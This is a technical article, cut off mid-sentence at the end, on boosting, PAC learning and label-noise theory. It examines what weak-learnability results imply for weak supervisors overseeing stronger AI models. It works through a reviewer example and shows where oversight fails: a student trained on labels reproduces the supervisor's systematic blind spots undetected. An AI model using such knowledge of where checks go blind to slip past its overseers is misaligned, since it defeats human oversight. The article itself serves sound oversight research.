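# What boosting theory's weak learnability guarantees do and do not promise for oversight

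## The question and the learning theory it rests on

Boosting is a family of machine learning methods that combine many inaccurate prediction rules into one accurate rule. The theory began in the late 1980s, when the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a procedure that can always find a rule slightly better than guessing can be used by another procedure to reach any desired accuracy. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it can.

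AI safety researchers have a problem that sounds similar. They want to oversee AI systems, which means using a supervisor's verdicts on a system's work to judge, correct or train it, and they expect the supervisor to be less capable than the system. If weak learners can become strong, perhaps weak supervisors can train or check much stronger systems. Whether the theorems support that inference depends on what they assume about the labels and the learner.

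### A reviewer who is right 80% of the time

Suppose a company uses a capable AI model to write changes to its software. A human reviewer labels each change safe or unsafe and is right 80% of the time. The company then trains a copy of the model on these labels to judge future changes. The reviewer is the supervisor (a smaller model or a panel could also fill this role), and the copy is the student. Can the student be right more than 80% of the time?

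In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues described an extreme version of the problem, in which a superhuman model writes a million lines of complicated code and no human can reliably tell whether it is safe to run. They argued that a strong student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels could simply learn to imitate the supervisor, errors included, since the training rewards that. But they also thought that a model that can write complicated code probably already has some grasp of whether the code does what the user wanted, and if so, the labels only have to draw out that knowledge. In their experiments, students consistently outperformed their supervisors. In the experiments in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), however, the weak model's accuracy limited the fine-tuned strong model's accuracy, because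 the strong model learned to emulate the weak one's mistakes.

The 80% figure does not settle the matter, because very different reviewers can reach it. One reviewer might understand every change but slip at random on one in five. Another might judge everything correctly except changes to encryption code, which make up a fifth of the changes and which this reviewer always gets wrong. The first reviewer's labels contradict one another on similar changes, and a student can look for the pattern that most of them follow. The second reviewer's mistakes follow a consistent pattern, and nothing in the labels shows that it is wrong.

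### Probably approximately correct learning

Most of the relevant theorems use a framework that Valiant (1984) introduced in *A Theory of the Learnable* and that later became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025) sets out the usual modern form in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*.

An instance is one thing to classify, here a code change described by a list of attributes, such as whether it adds a network call or passes the existing tests. The target rule is the function that gives the true answer, safe or unsafe, for every instance. The learner does not know the target rule, but does know a class of candidate rules that contains it. Instances come from a fixed probability distribution, which can be any distribution and is also unknown to the learner. The learner receives examples, each consisting of an instance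 drawn independently from the distribution and its true label. From these it produces a hypothesis, its own rule for telling safe changes from unsafe ones.

The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a fresh instance from the same distribution. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of rules if, for every target rule in the class, every distribution, and every choice of two small numbers ε and δ, it outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. The ε ("approximately") allows for rare cases that may never appear among the examples, and the δ ("probably") allows for an unrepresentative sample. The algorithm must also be efficient, so the number of examples and the computing time it needs may grow, roughly, only polynomially as the problem gets larger and ε and δ get smaller.

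The fixed distribution limits what a PAC guarantee covers. Servedio compares the learner to an animal that knows which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Similarly, a PAC guarantee about this year's code changes would not extend to changes written in a programming language that the company adopts next year.

To illustrate the definition, suppose 20 yes-or-no attributes describe each change, and the true rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "passes the tests and adds no network call". A conjunction can require an attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or omit it, so there are 3^20 candidates, about 3.5 billion. One algorithm starts with a rule that no change can satisfy, because it requires every attribute to be both present and absent. It then removes every condition that any safe example violates. The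 remaining rule agrees with every label in the sample.

Agreement with the sample is enough if the sample contains

m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

examples, where |H| is the number of candidate rules. A rule with error above ε agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and this m is large enough that the chances of all the bad candidates together come to no more than δ. For an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives (21.97 + 4.61) / 0.05, or about 532 examples. That is a modest number for picking one good rule out of 3.5 billion.

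But all 532 labels have to be correct. If the reviewer marks as safe a single change that adds a network call, the algorithm permanently removes the condition "adds no network call". If the reviewer passes one unsafe change in five, the algorithm will soon remove both genuine conditions, and the finished rule will block almost nothing. Other algorithms handle wrong labels far better, under conditions that vary from theorem to theorem, but the basic definition assumes that every label is correct. Valiant's original learner could put questions to an oracle, which Valiant said "may be a human expert" in a real system, but the mathematics assumes that the expert never makes a mistake.

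### Three meanings of "weak"

In Schapire's definition, a weak learner is an algorithm that receives correctly labelled examples and returns, with high probability, a rule whose error is at most 1/2 − γ. The edge γ can be small, so the rule may be right on only 51% of instances, but the algorithm has to achieve an edge on every distribution. A strong learner can reach any accuracy, as in the PAC definition. Schapire proved that a class of rules with a weak learner also has a strong one. The proof uses a booster, a procedure that calls the weak learner repeatedly and changes the mix of examples each time to focus it on the harder ones. To do this, the booster has to identify the examples that earlier rules got wrong, which it can do because the labels are correct.

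A weak supervisor is a source of labels, some of them wrong. In the main experiments of Burns and colleagues, the supervisors were small language models that the researchers trained on true labels and then used to label new examples for a larger model. In this arrangement a strong learner gets poor labels. A reviewer's 80% accuracy and a weak learner's 51% measure different things. The weak learner's 51% holds on any distribution, including one made up only of cases that earlier rules got wrong, because the learner can return a new rule each time. The reviewer's 80% is an average over one particular mix of code changes, and the reviewer with the blind spot scores zero on the changes to encryption code.

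*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) defines "weak data" as a supply of answers of which only a small fraction β need be correct. It pairs this data with a learner that can fit any data set exactly, and notes that this leaves boosting's assumptions "inverted". It also assumes a check that can identify a correct answer. For a yes-or-no question, such a check would make the supervisor unnecessary, since one could try "safe" and then "unsafe" and see which passes. The idea suits open-ended tasks where finding an answer is much harder than checking it, such as writing a program to pass a set of tests.

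The meanings are easy to confuse because researchers have themselves linked boosting to oversight. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) traces the conversion of weak learners into strong ones back to boosting in its survey of earlier work, and presents the work of Burns and colleagues as the same problem in the setting of superhuman AI. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) makes the connection more literal by applying boosting to the supervisors themselves. The researchers train a series of weak models, each of which gives more weight to the samples that were difficult for its predecessor. These methods are reasonable to try, but Schapire's theorem does not cover a student that learns from wrong labels.

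### Error against the truth and disagreement with the labels

When labels can be wrong, there are two ways to score a student. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) defines the risk of a hypothesis as the probability that it differs from the true answer, and its disagreement rate as the probability that it differs from the label supplied by the possibly faulty source.

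The gap between the two can be wide. A student that copies the 80% reviewer perfectly has a disagreement rate of zero and is wrong 20% of the time. A perfect student disagrees with the reviewer on 20% of changes. The reverse inference fails, however: a student that disagrees on 20% of changes may be perfect, or it may have reproduced all of the reviewer's mistakes and added as many of its own, in which case it is wrong 40% of the time. More information about the reviewer's errors narrows the range. If the reviewer slips independently at rate η, as the careless one does, then

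disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η) × true error,

so a student with a true error of 5% disagrees with the labels on 23% of changes. For a reviewer with patterned errors, the same student's disagreement rate could be anywhere from 15% to 25%.

The company in the example can measure only disagreement, unless it gets correct labels from another source. Burns and colleagues could measure true error because they chose tasks with known answers, and they acknowledge that nobody will have such answers for tasks humans cannot evaluate.

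### Kinds of wrong label

Theorists have studied many models of how labels go wrong. The main ones, in rough order from chance to malice, are these:

- Random classification noise: every label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half.
- Class-conditional noise: the probability of a flip depends on the true answer, as when a reviewer misses unsafe changes more often than they reject safe ones.
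- Massart noise: the probability of a flip varies from instance to instance but never exceeds a fixed bound below one half.
- Tsybakov noise: the probability can come arbitrarily close to one half, provided that such difficult instances are rare.
- Malicious classification noise: chance picks out some of the examples, and an adversary decides whether to flip their labels.
- Agnostic learning: the labels can arise in any way at all, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in a given class.
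- Malicious noise: chance picks out some of the examples, and an adversary replaces them, instances as well as labels.
- Nasty noise: an adversary looks at the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace, up to a fixed budget. Diochnos classes this as a poisoning attack rather than as noise.

The careless reviewer fits random classification noise exactly. The reviewer with the blind spot does not fit the Massart or Tsybakov models, because the probability of a wrong label on encryption code is one. Agnostic learning and nasty noise both allow for such a reviewer. Real supervisors probably fall between these two reviewers. Burns and colleagues note that their weak models' errors depend on the instance and are therefore much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

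### Four questions for any guarantee

Four questions show how close a theorem or an experiment comes to the reviewer's situation.

1. Where do the labels come from? In PAC learning they come from the target rule and are always right. In oversight they come from the supervisor, and the kind of mistake matters as well as the number.
2. Which distributions does the result cover? The PAC definition covers all of them, on condition that the learner faces the same one in training and in use. Some theorems hold only for particular distributions, and an experiment gives direct evidence only about the data its authors tried.
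3. What may the learner be? Some theorems restrict it to a narrow class of rules and others let it fit anything. No conjunction can reproduce all the labels of the reviewer with the blind spot, so a student confined to conjunctions cannot copy that reviewer exactly. A large neural network can.
4. Which error does the result bound? PAC learning bounds error against the truth. Agnostic learning bounds disagreement with the labels, and if the class of rules includes one that matches the supervisor's verdicts, a student that copies every mistake meets the guarantee in full.

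## Schapire's theorem and AdaBoost: turning a slight edge into high accuracy

Weak learning began as a way to show how hard some learning problems are. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that an efficient algorithm for learning Boolean formulae, finite automata or shallow threshold circuits (a simplified kind of neural network) could also break the RSA cryptosystem. To make the result as strong as possible, they proved it even for weak learners, algorithms that only slightly outperform guessing. This raised the question of whether weak learning is any easier than strong learning, or whether every class of rules that has a weak learner also has a strong one.

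*Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting* (Kearns, 1988), a machine learning class project, ruled out the most obvious way to prove this, running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote. In the counterexample, each instance has five yes-or-no attributes, and the correct answer is "yes" whenever the first is present. Every "yes" instance lacks exactly one of the other four: the second attribute in 51% of cases, the third in 24%, the fourth in 24% and the fifth in 1%. The weak learner starts with a rule that requires all five attributes. It drops a requirement whenever a "yes" example violates it, and stops as soon as the rule accepts noticeably more than half of the "yes" instances.

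In 51% of runs, the first "yes" example lacks the second attribute. The learner drops the requirement for that attribute and stops, with a rule that accepts 51% of the "yes" instances. These runs all produce the same rule and they form the majority, so a vote over many runs still rejects the other 49%.

### Three runs and a majority vote

Schapire's construction avoids this repetition by changing the examples between runs. Suppose the weak learner returns a rule with an error of at most a, whatever distribution the examples come from. The construction has four steps:

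1. Run the weak learner on the original distribution. Call the resulting rule h₁.
2. Build a distribution on which h₁ is right exactly half the time. For each new example, toss a fair coin. On heads, draw examples until h₁ gets one right; on tails, draw until h₁ gets one wrong. Run the weak learner on these examples to obtain h₂.
3. Draw more examples and keep only those on which h₁ and h₂ disagree. Run the weak learner on these to obtain h₃.
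4. Output the majority vote of h₁, h₂ and h₃.

The coin toss in step 2 prevents the weak learner from succeeding by returning the exact opposite of h₁. If h₂ were trained only on h₁'s mistakes, that opposite would be right on every example but add no new information. On the balanced distribution, h₁ and its opposite both score exactly 50%, so a rule with an edge must contain some new information.

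Schapire proved that the majority vote has an error of at most 3a² − 2a³. A count shows where this comes from. Take 10,000 code changes and suppose that each rule is wrong on exactly 40% of its own distribution. Then h₁ is wrong on 4,000 changes and right on 6,000. The vote fails on a change if h₁ and h₂ are both wrong, or if they disagree and h₃ is wrong. How often each of these happens depends on where h₂ makes its mistakes, but the total does not:

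| Where h₂ makes its mistakes | h₁ and h₂ both wrong | h₁ and h₂ disagree | h₃ wrong on 40% of disagreements | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1,600 | 4,800 | 1,920 | 3,520 |
| Only where h₁ is wrong | 3,200 | 800 | 320 | 3,520 |
| Only where h₁ is right | 0 | 8,800 | 3,520 | 3,520 |

The vote is wrong on 35.2% of changes each time. A majority vote of three rules that erred independently, each with probability 0.40, would have the same error rate. Schapire's construction achieves this rate without assuming independence, because the filtering makes up for any overlap between the mistakes of h₁ and h₂.

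An improvement from 40% to 35.2% is small. But the whole procedure is now a learner in its own right, with an error of at most 35.2% on any distribution, so it can take the place of the weak learner in the same four steps. Each such level triples the number of calls to the original weak learner:

| Levels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at most | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
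| Calls at most | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 |

Progress is slow at first because each level increases a tiny edge by only about half. It becomes very fast once the error is small, since each level reduces an error of a to less than 3a². With a weak learner that is right 51% of the time, bringing the error below 1% takes twelve levels and up to 531,441 calls to the learner.

The construction also needs a lot of data. Once h₁ is accurate, its mistakes are rare, and the procedure has to search for them. If the target error is ε, Schapire's first version draws up to 4/ε labelled examples on average for each one it keeps, or about 1,700 at the last level in the table. Schapire reduced this to about 140 by replacing h₁ during training with a copy altered to give the wrong answer some of the time, which makes mistakes easier to find. To do this, the procedure needs the correct answer, which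 Schapire could assume it has because every training example comes with its correct label.

### How AdaBoost reweights the examples

In *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, Freund (1990) replaced the nested votes with a single large majority vote and showed that it uses the smallest possible number of rules. AdaBoost, the best-known booster, followed in 1995. In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) derived it from a method for dividing resources among several options without knowing in advance which will do best.

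AdaBoost works on a fixed sample of n labelled examples. It gives each example a weight, which starts at 1/n, and repeats the following steps for T rounds:

1. The weak learner receives the weighted sample and returns a rule. The rule's weighted error, ε, is the total weight of the examples that it gets wrong.
2. AdaBoost gives the rule a voting weight of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so more accurate rules count for more.
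3. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each example that the rule got wrong by exp(α) and the weight of each other example by exp(−α). It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

The final rule is the weighted majority vote of all T rules. If a rule has a weighted error of 0.40, step 3 makes each example it missed 1.5 times heavier relative to the others. The missed examples then carry half the total weight, much as in Schapire's balanced distribution. After ten such rounds, an example that all ten rules missed weighs about 58 times as much as one that all ten got right.

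Schapire (2002), in *Advances in Boosting*, gives a short proof that this works. Write each label y as +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the weighted sum of the rules' answers on instance x. If the vote is wrong on an example, then y × f(x) is zero or negative, so exp(−y × f(x)) is at least 1. The share of training examples that the vote gets wrong is therefore no larger than the average of exp(−y × f(x)) over the sample. That average equals the product of the factors by which AdaBoost rescaled the weights. In a round with weighted error 1/2 − γ, the factor is √(1 − 4γ²), which is at most exp(−2γ²). If every rule has an edge of at least γ, it follows that

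training error ≤ exp(−2γ²T).

With γ = 0.1, the bound drops below 1% after 231 rounds. After 461 rounds it drops below 1/10,000, so on a sample of 10,000 training examples the vote must be right on every one. The number of rounds needed grows with 1/γ², so with γ = 0.01, getting below 1% takes 23,026 rounds.

### From the training sample to new cases

The training error concerns examples whose labels the booster already has, while the company in the reviewer example wants to judge new code changes. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, settled in July how well the final vote does on these. Suppose the weak learner has an edge of at least γ on every reweighting of the sample, and AdaBoost runs for at least ln(n)/γ² rounds. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on fresh instances from the same distribution is at most a constant times

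d ln(nγ²/d) / (nγ²) + ln(1/δ) / n.

Here d is the VC dimension of the weak rules, a standard measure of their flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of instances that the rules can label in every possible way. The bound shrinks as nγ²/d grows, so a learner with an edge of 0.01 needs 100 times as many examples as one with an edge of 0.1 to get the same main term. The idea for the proof came from exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5.

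The bound is tight because AdaBoost performs this badly with some weak learners. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert (2023), in *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner*, constructed one that has the required edge on every distribution AdaBoost passes to it. But AdaBoost always gives every training example some weight, which reveals which instances are missing from the sample, and this weak learner returns rules that do slightly worse than chance on some of the missing ones. Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, had already found a method that needs less data. It runs a version of AdaBoost on many overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote of the resulting majority votes. To reach an error of ε, it needs on the order of d/(γ²ε) + ln(1/δ)/ε examples, and they proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

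Even if the weak learner is built to spoil the result, AdaBoost therefore needs only a logarithmic factor more data. This would be valuable for oversight, where people may not trust the models they are combining. But it requires correct labels and a weak learner that has an edge on every distribution.

### Where the proofs use the labels and the edge

Both boosters use the labels in every round. Schapire's step 2 uses them to sort examples by whether h₁ got them right, and AdaBoost uses them to determine which weights to raise. If a label is wrong, a rule that gives the true answer on that example counts as mistaken, and AdaBoost raises the example's weight each time. The weak learner's edge also depends on correct labels.

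The edge has to exist on every distribution because the booster keeps changing the distribution. Kearns showed that an edge on the original distribution is not enough. His example uses the problem of recognizing squares in modular arithmetic, on which cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can noticeably beat guessing. Kearns added two easy cases that together make up 1% of the distribution. A learner that answers these two correctly and guesses at random on everything else is right 50.5% of the time. Under the cryptographic assumption, no efficient learner does noticeably better, so this edge cannot be boosted. A booster would soon shift the weight away from the two easy cases, and the edge would vanish.

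A second counterexample, which does not rely on cryptography, uses monotone Boolean functions. These are yes-or-no rules in which adding an attribute never changes the answer from yes to no. For instance, a rule for flagging unsafe code changes would be monotone if every attribute were a warning sign, because adding a warning sign would never remove a flag. Kearns and Valiant showed that when all combinations of attributes are equally likely, monotone functions are weakly learnable but not strongly learnable. Schapire cites this result as a reason the equivalence of weak and strong learnability had seemed doubtful.

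In *On Learning Monotone Boolean Functions*, Blum, Burch and Langford used a very simple weak learner for monotone functions. It picks the best of three rules: always answer yes, always answer no, or answer yes if at least half of the attributes are present. With n attributes, they proved that its error is at most 1/2 − 0.04/√n, which for 100 attributes means an accuracy of at least 50.4%. They also proved that no algorithm that uses a polynomial number of examples can guarantee an edge of larger order than (log n)/√n, even if it can request the label of any instance.

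The instances with exactly half of the attributes show why high accuracy is out of reach. Adding an attribute to one of these instances always leads outside the group. A monotone function can therefore answer no on instances with fewer attributes, yes on instances with more, and anything within the group. With 100 attributes, the group contains about 8% of all instances, or roughly 10^29 of them. If the answers within it are random, a learner that has seen a few million labels can only guess on the rest, and it will be wrong on about 4% of all instances. A booster would concentrate on this group because the remaining mistakes are there, but no learner has an edge on it.

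### An edge everywhere means that a good vote already exists

An edge on every distribution is a much stronger condition than an accuracy of 51% suggests, and a result from game theory shows how strong. The game uses a table with one row for each weak rule and one column for each example, with +1 where the rule is right and −1 where it is wrong. One player chooses a distribution over the examples to make the average score low, and the other chooses a rule to make it high. Under the weak learning assumption, for every distribution some rule has an error of at most 1/2 − γ, and so an average score of at least 2γ.

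John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games of this kind. If both players may use weighted mixtures, the order in which they choose makes no difference to the score they can secure. So the player who chooses rules can commit first, to a single weighting of the rules, and still score at least 2γ on every example:

if, for every distribution over examples, some rule scores at least 2γ on average,
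then some fixed weighting of the rules scores at least 2γ on every single example.

For each example, the rules that classify it correctly hold at least 1/2 + γ of the total weight, so a weighted majority vote makes no mistakes. Conversely, if such a weighting exists, the rules' weighted average accuracy is at least 1/2 + γ on any distribution over the examples, so at least one rule must be that accurate. On a finite set of examples, the weak learning assumption is therefore equivalent to the existence of such a weighting.

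Three rules and three examples illustrate this. Suppose each rule misses just one example, a different one for each rule. On any distribution, at least one example has a weight of 1/3 or less, so the rule that misses it has an error of at most 1/3 and an edge of at least 1/6. An equal vote of the three rules is right on every example by two to one, so the share of correct votes is 2/3, or 1/2 + 1/6. If we add a fourth example that all three rules get wrong, no rule has an edge on a distribution that puts all its weight on that example, and no weighting of the votes gets the example right.

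AdaBoost finds a vote of this kind in practice. Høgsgaard shows that after ln(n)/γ² rounds, the rules that are right on each of the n training examples outweigh those that are wrong by more than γ/2 of the total weight. With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.1, this takes 922 rounds and gives the correct side more than 52.5% of the weight on every example. The minimax theorem guarantees that a vote exists that gives it at least 60%.

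Boosting thus finds a vote whose existence the assumption already implies. Schapire also stated the theorem in reverse. If no efficient algorithm can learn a class to 99.9% accuracy, then on some distribution none can do even slightly better than guessing. Anyone who claims to have a weak learner for a hard problem is therefore claiming, in effect, that the problem can be solved efficiently.

### Judges on the hardest questions

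Suppose the weak rules are the verdicts of a fixed group of human or model judges. The weak learning assumption then requires that some judge beats chance on each possible selection of questions, including a selection of only those that most of the group gets wrong. If the assumption holds, then by the minimax argument some fixed weighting of the judges favours the right answer on every question. A judge's average accuracy is little evidence that it holds, because a booster would pick out exactly the encryption changes that the reviewer with the blind spot gets wrong. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would not help. The assumption also fails, even without a systematic mistake, if the judges can only guess on some type of question, because none of them has an edge there.

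A weak learner has an advantage over such judges because it receives the correct labels for each new selection. If a selection is one difficult change repeated many times, the learner can read the label and return a rule that always gives that answer. A judge who faces the same change has no label to read, because the judge's task is to supply it.

Boosting requires more of its weak rules when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose the reviewer has to classify each change as safe, accidentally unsafe or deliberately unsafe, and always recognizes safe changes but can only guess whether an unsafe one was deliberate. This reviewer is right at least half the time on any distribution, well above the one third expected from guessing, yet boosting cannot separate the accidents from the sabotage. Schapire used an example of this form to show that beating 1/k is not enough when there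 are k possible answers. The rules have to be right on slightly more than half of every distribution, however large k is.

The theorem applies directly in some settings. The company might later learn the truth about some changes, when a fault comes to light or specialists spend a week on a single change. It could then train small models on those cases and boost them. If the models keep an edge on every reweighting of the sample, their combined vote will be highly accurate on similar changes. Here the models are the weak learners, and the labels come from a source that is reliable even on hard cases. Capable AI systems are difficult to oversee largely because such a source may not exist for much of their work.

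If the company runs AdaBoost on its reviewer's labels instead, the outcome depends on the kind of mistakes the reviewer makes. The reviewer with the blind spot follows a consistent rule, so a weak learner may well have an edge in predicting that reviewer's verdicts on every distribution. If it does, the bounds guarantee that the final vote will agree with the reviewer on nearly every new change, so it will be wrong on about 20% of them, including nearly all the changes to encryption code. The careless reviewer's mistakes are random, and AdaBoost gives more and more weight to the changes this reviewer mislabelled, so boosting under random errors needs a separate theory. Schapire's theorem assumes correct labels, so it does not limit the true error of a student that learns from either reviewer.

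## Independent random label errors: a case where the student does beat its supervisor

The careless reviewer gets one in five labels wrong, at random. A student trained on these labels can become more accurate than the reviewer, and with enough labels its error can fall below any chosen level. Angluin and Laird (1988) proved this in *Learning From Noisy Examples* for any finite class of rules that contains the true one.

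Angluin and Laird's model is PAC learning with random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η. They illustrate it with a customs official learning to recognize smugglers by sight, from inspections that sometimes miss a hidden stash or catch an innocent traveller with someone else's contraband. The rate η has to be below one half, because at one half the labels are fair coin tosses and contain no information about the true rule.

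### Why the best fit to the labels is the truest rule

Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer on a share e of instances. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or if the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. Multiplying the probabilities is valid because a flip is equally likely on every instance, whether or not the rule gets it right. The sum is the formula given earlier for independent slips:

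disagreement rate = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

With η = 0.3, a rule with a true error of 2% disagrees with 30.8% of the labels, while a perfect rule disagrees with 30%. Since 1 − 2η is positive, a rule with more true errors always has a higher disagreement rate:

| True error of the rule | Disagreement at η = 0.3 | Disagreement at η = 0.45 | Disagreement at η = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
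| 0% | 30% | 45% | 49% |
| 2% | 30.8% | 45.2% | 49.04% |
| 10% | 34% | 46% | 49.2% |
| 25% | 40% | 47.5% | 49.5% |

Ranking the rules by how well they fit the noisy labels therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how well they fit the true ones. The student only has to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels, and it never finds out which labels were wrong.

### The cost in labels

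The ranking holds for long-run rates, and a small sample can scramble it. At η = 0.49, a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with only 0.2 percentage points more of the labels than a perfect rule does. In general, the gap between the perfect rule and any rule with an error of at least ε is at least ε(1 − 2η). If the sample is large enough to measure every rule's disagreement rate to within half this gap, none of these bad rules can come out ahead. By a standard bound on how far sample averages stray, that takes

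m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples, where |H| is again the number of candidate rules and δ the permitted chance of failure. The factor 1 − 2η is squared because measuring a gap half as wide takes four times as many examples. For the earlier problem of choosing among 3.5 billion conjunctions, with an error below 5% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Noise rate η | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
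|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | 1 | 2.8 | 6.25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Labels needed | 21,800 | 60,600 | 136,000 | 2.2 million | 54.5 million |

The company would thus need about 60,600 labels from a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time to get a student that is wrong less than 5% of the time. Even without noise, the formula requires far more than the 532 examples calculated earlier, because it divides by ε² instead of ε. Angluin and Laird mention a better bound in Laird's doctoral dissertation that grows only with 1/ε.

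A supervisor who barely beats chance is enough when its errors are random noise. If the supervisor is right with probability 1/2 + γ, the noise multiplies the number of labels the student needs by 1/(4γ²). AdaBoost's number of rounds also grows with 1/γ². The guarantee covers the student's error against the truth, which is the error that matters for oversight.

### Finding out the noise rate

To use the formula, the learner needs an upper bound on η that is below one half. The company could get one by having specialists recheck a random sample of the reviewer's labels. Angluin and Laird showed that the noisy labels alone are also enough. The true rule disagrees with a share η of them and every other rule disagrees with at least as many, so the lowest disagreement rate in the class is an estimate of η.

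Their procedure tries the bounds 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, each time halving the distance to one half. For each bound, it draws a new, larger sample and finds the lowest disagreement rate of any rule. It stops when that rate is below the bound by more than a safety margin, which starts at 1/8 and halves each round. With η = 0.2, the lowest rate will be about 20%, so the procedure rejects 1/4, which requires a rate below 12.5%, and accepts 3/8, which requires one below 31.25%. Diochnos proves that, when the procedure succeeds, the final bound is at least a quarter as far from one half as η is. Using the bound in place of η therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by at most 16.

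### Why random errors cancel out

The best rule can still be hard to find when there are enough labels. Angluin and Laird proved that minimizing disagreements with the labels is NP-hard even for conjunctions that never require an attribute to be absent, so no efficient algorithm can do it on every sample unless P = NP. They avoided this minimization for conjunctions by testing each condition separately.

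Their algorithm counts how many of the changes that violate a condition are labelled safe, whereas the algorithm for correct labels removes the condition at the first such change. Take the condition "adds no network call" and 1,000 changes that violate it. If the condition belongs to the true rule, all 1,000 are unsafe, and a reviewer with η = 0.2 will label about 200 of them safe by mistake. If the condition does not belong and half of these changes are really safe, the reviewer will label about 500 of them safe. The learner keeps the conditions whose share of safe labels is near η and drops those whose share is clearly higher.

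Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, turned this idea into a general method. In the statistical query model, a learner cannot examine individual examples. It can only ask for approximate statistics, such as the share of all changes that edit documentation and are safe. Random flips distort such a statistic in a way that simple arithmetic can undo. Suppose 30% of changes edit documentation, and 27% of all changes edit documentation and are safe. A reviewer with η = 0.2 will correctly label four fifths of that 27% safe, and will also label one fifth of the remaining 3% safe, which makes 22.2%. To recover the true figure, the learner subtracts 0.2 × 30% and divides by 1 − 2η:

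(22.2% − 6%) / 0.6 = 27%.

If a class of rules is efficiently learnable from statistical queries, it is also efficiently learnable from randomly flipped labels, at any noise rate below one half. Kearns found that practically every class known to be efficiently learnable from correct labels meets this condition.

The notable exception is parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of attributes from a hidden subset are present. With correct labels, a learner can identify the subset by solving a system of linear equations. Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm can learn parity from statistical queries, and knew of no efficient algorithm that could learn it from noisy labels. The formula for m still applies to parity, so a modest number of noisy labels is enough to determine the subset, but finding it may take too long.

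### Mistakes that repeat

Random errors have to be unrelated to the instance to cancel, but their rate can vary over time. Kearns also considered an adversary who sets each example's flip probability before seeing any of the instances, and who may set some of them to one. As long as the average stays below one half, exactly the same classes remain efficiently learnable. A reviewer who gets everything wrong on Friday afternoons would therefore do little harm if Friday's changes are like any other day's. But Kearns warned that if the errors can depend on the input, efficient learning seems possible in far fewer cases.

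A supervisor's mistakes usually depend on the input. A reviewer who misjudges a change because it uses an unfamiliar library or has a well-hidden flaw will probably misjudge a similar change next week. A model that runs without random sampling always gives the same verdict on the same input. The company could easily check for this by submitting some changes twice. If a reviewer errs independently 20% of the time, the two verdicts will differ on 32% of changes. If the verdicts almost always match, most of the mistakes are not independent.

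A choice between two candidate rules shows why this matters. One is the true rule. The other is the rule that the reviewer with the blind spot follows, which is wrong only on changes to encryption code. On 10,000 labelled changes, the expected numbers of disagreements are:

| Who supplied the labels | True rule | Blind-spot rule |
|---|---|---|
| Careless reviewer | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Reviewer with the blind spot | 2,000 | 0 |

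Both reviewers are right 80% of the time, but a student that minimizes disagreements will choose the true rule when trained on the reviewer with random errors and the blind-spot rule when trained on the other. More labels from the reviewer with the blind spot make the wrong choice more certain. The procedure for estimating η also fails. The blind-spot rule matches every label from that reviewer, so the lowest disagreement rate is zero and the procedure would stop at its first bound, 1/4. It would do the same if encryption changes made up 40% of the total and the reviewer got them all wrong.

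This can happen even when the reviewer labels some encryption changes correctly. If the reviewer mislabels 60% of encryption changes and nothing else, the true rule disagrees with 1,200 of the 10,000 labels and the blind-spot rule with only 800. Angluin and Laird gave a similar example with two kinds of instance, a rare kind (10%) whose labels are wrong 60% of the time and a common kind (90%) whose labels are wrong 48% of the time. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of all labels, while a rule that is wrong on every rare instance but right on the common ones disagrees with only 47.2%. An average error rate below one half therefore does not ensure that the true rule fits the labels best, and theorems about errors whose rate varies by question usually require a rate below one half on each question.

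The result also depends on which rules the student can express. If its class contained the true rule but nothing close to the blind-spot rule, the true rule might still fit best. To arrange this, the company would have to know in advance what kind of rule the truth is and what kind of mistakes its reviewer makes. A large neural network can express both rules, and the supervisor's rule fits the labels better. If the network still ends up closer to the truth than to its supervisor, the cause must be its earlier training or the way training searches among rules.

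### Random and repeated errors in reinforcement learning

The same contrast appears when companies train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each question, an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the approved answers more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the checker errs at random. In their simplified model of training, the outcome depends on the sign of

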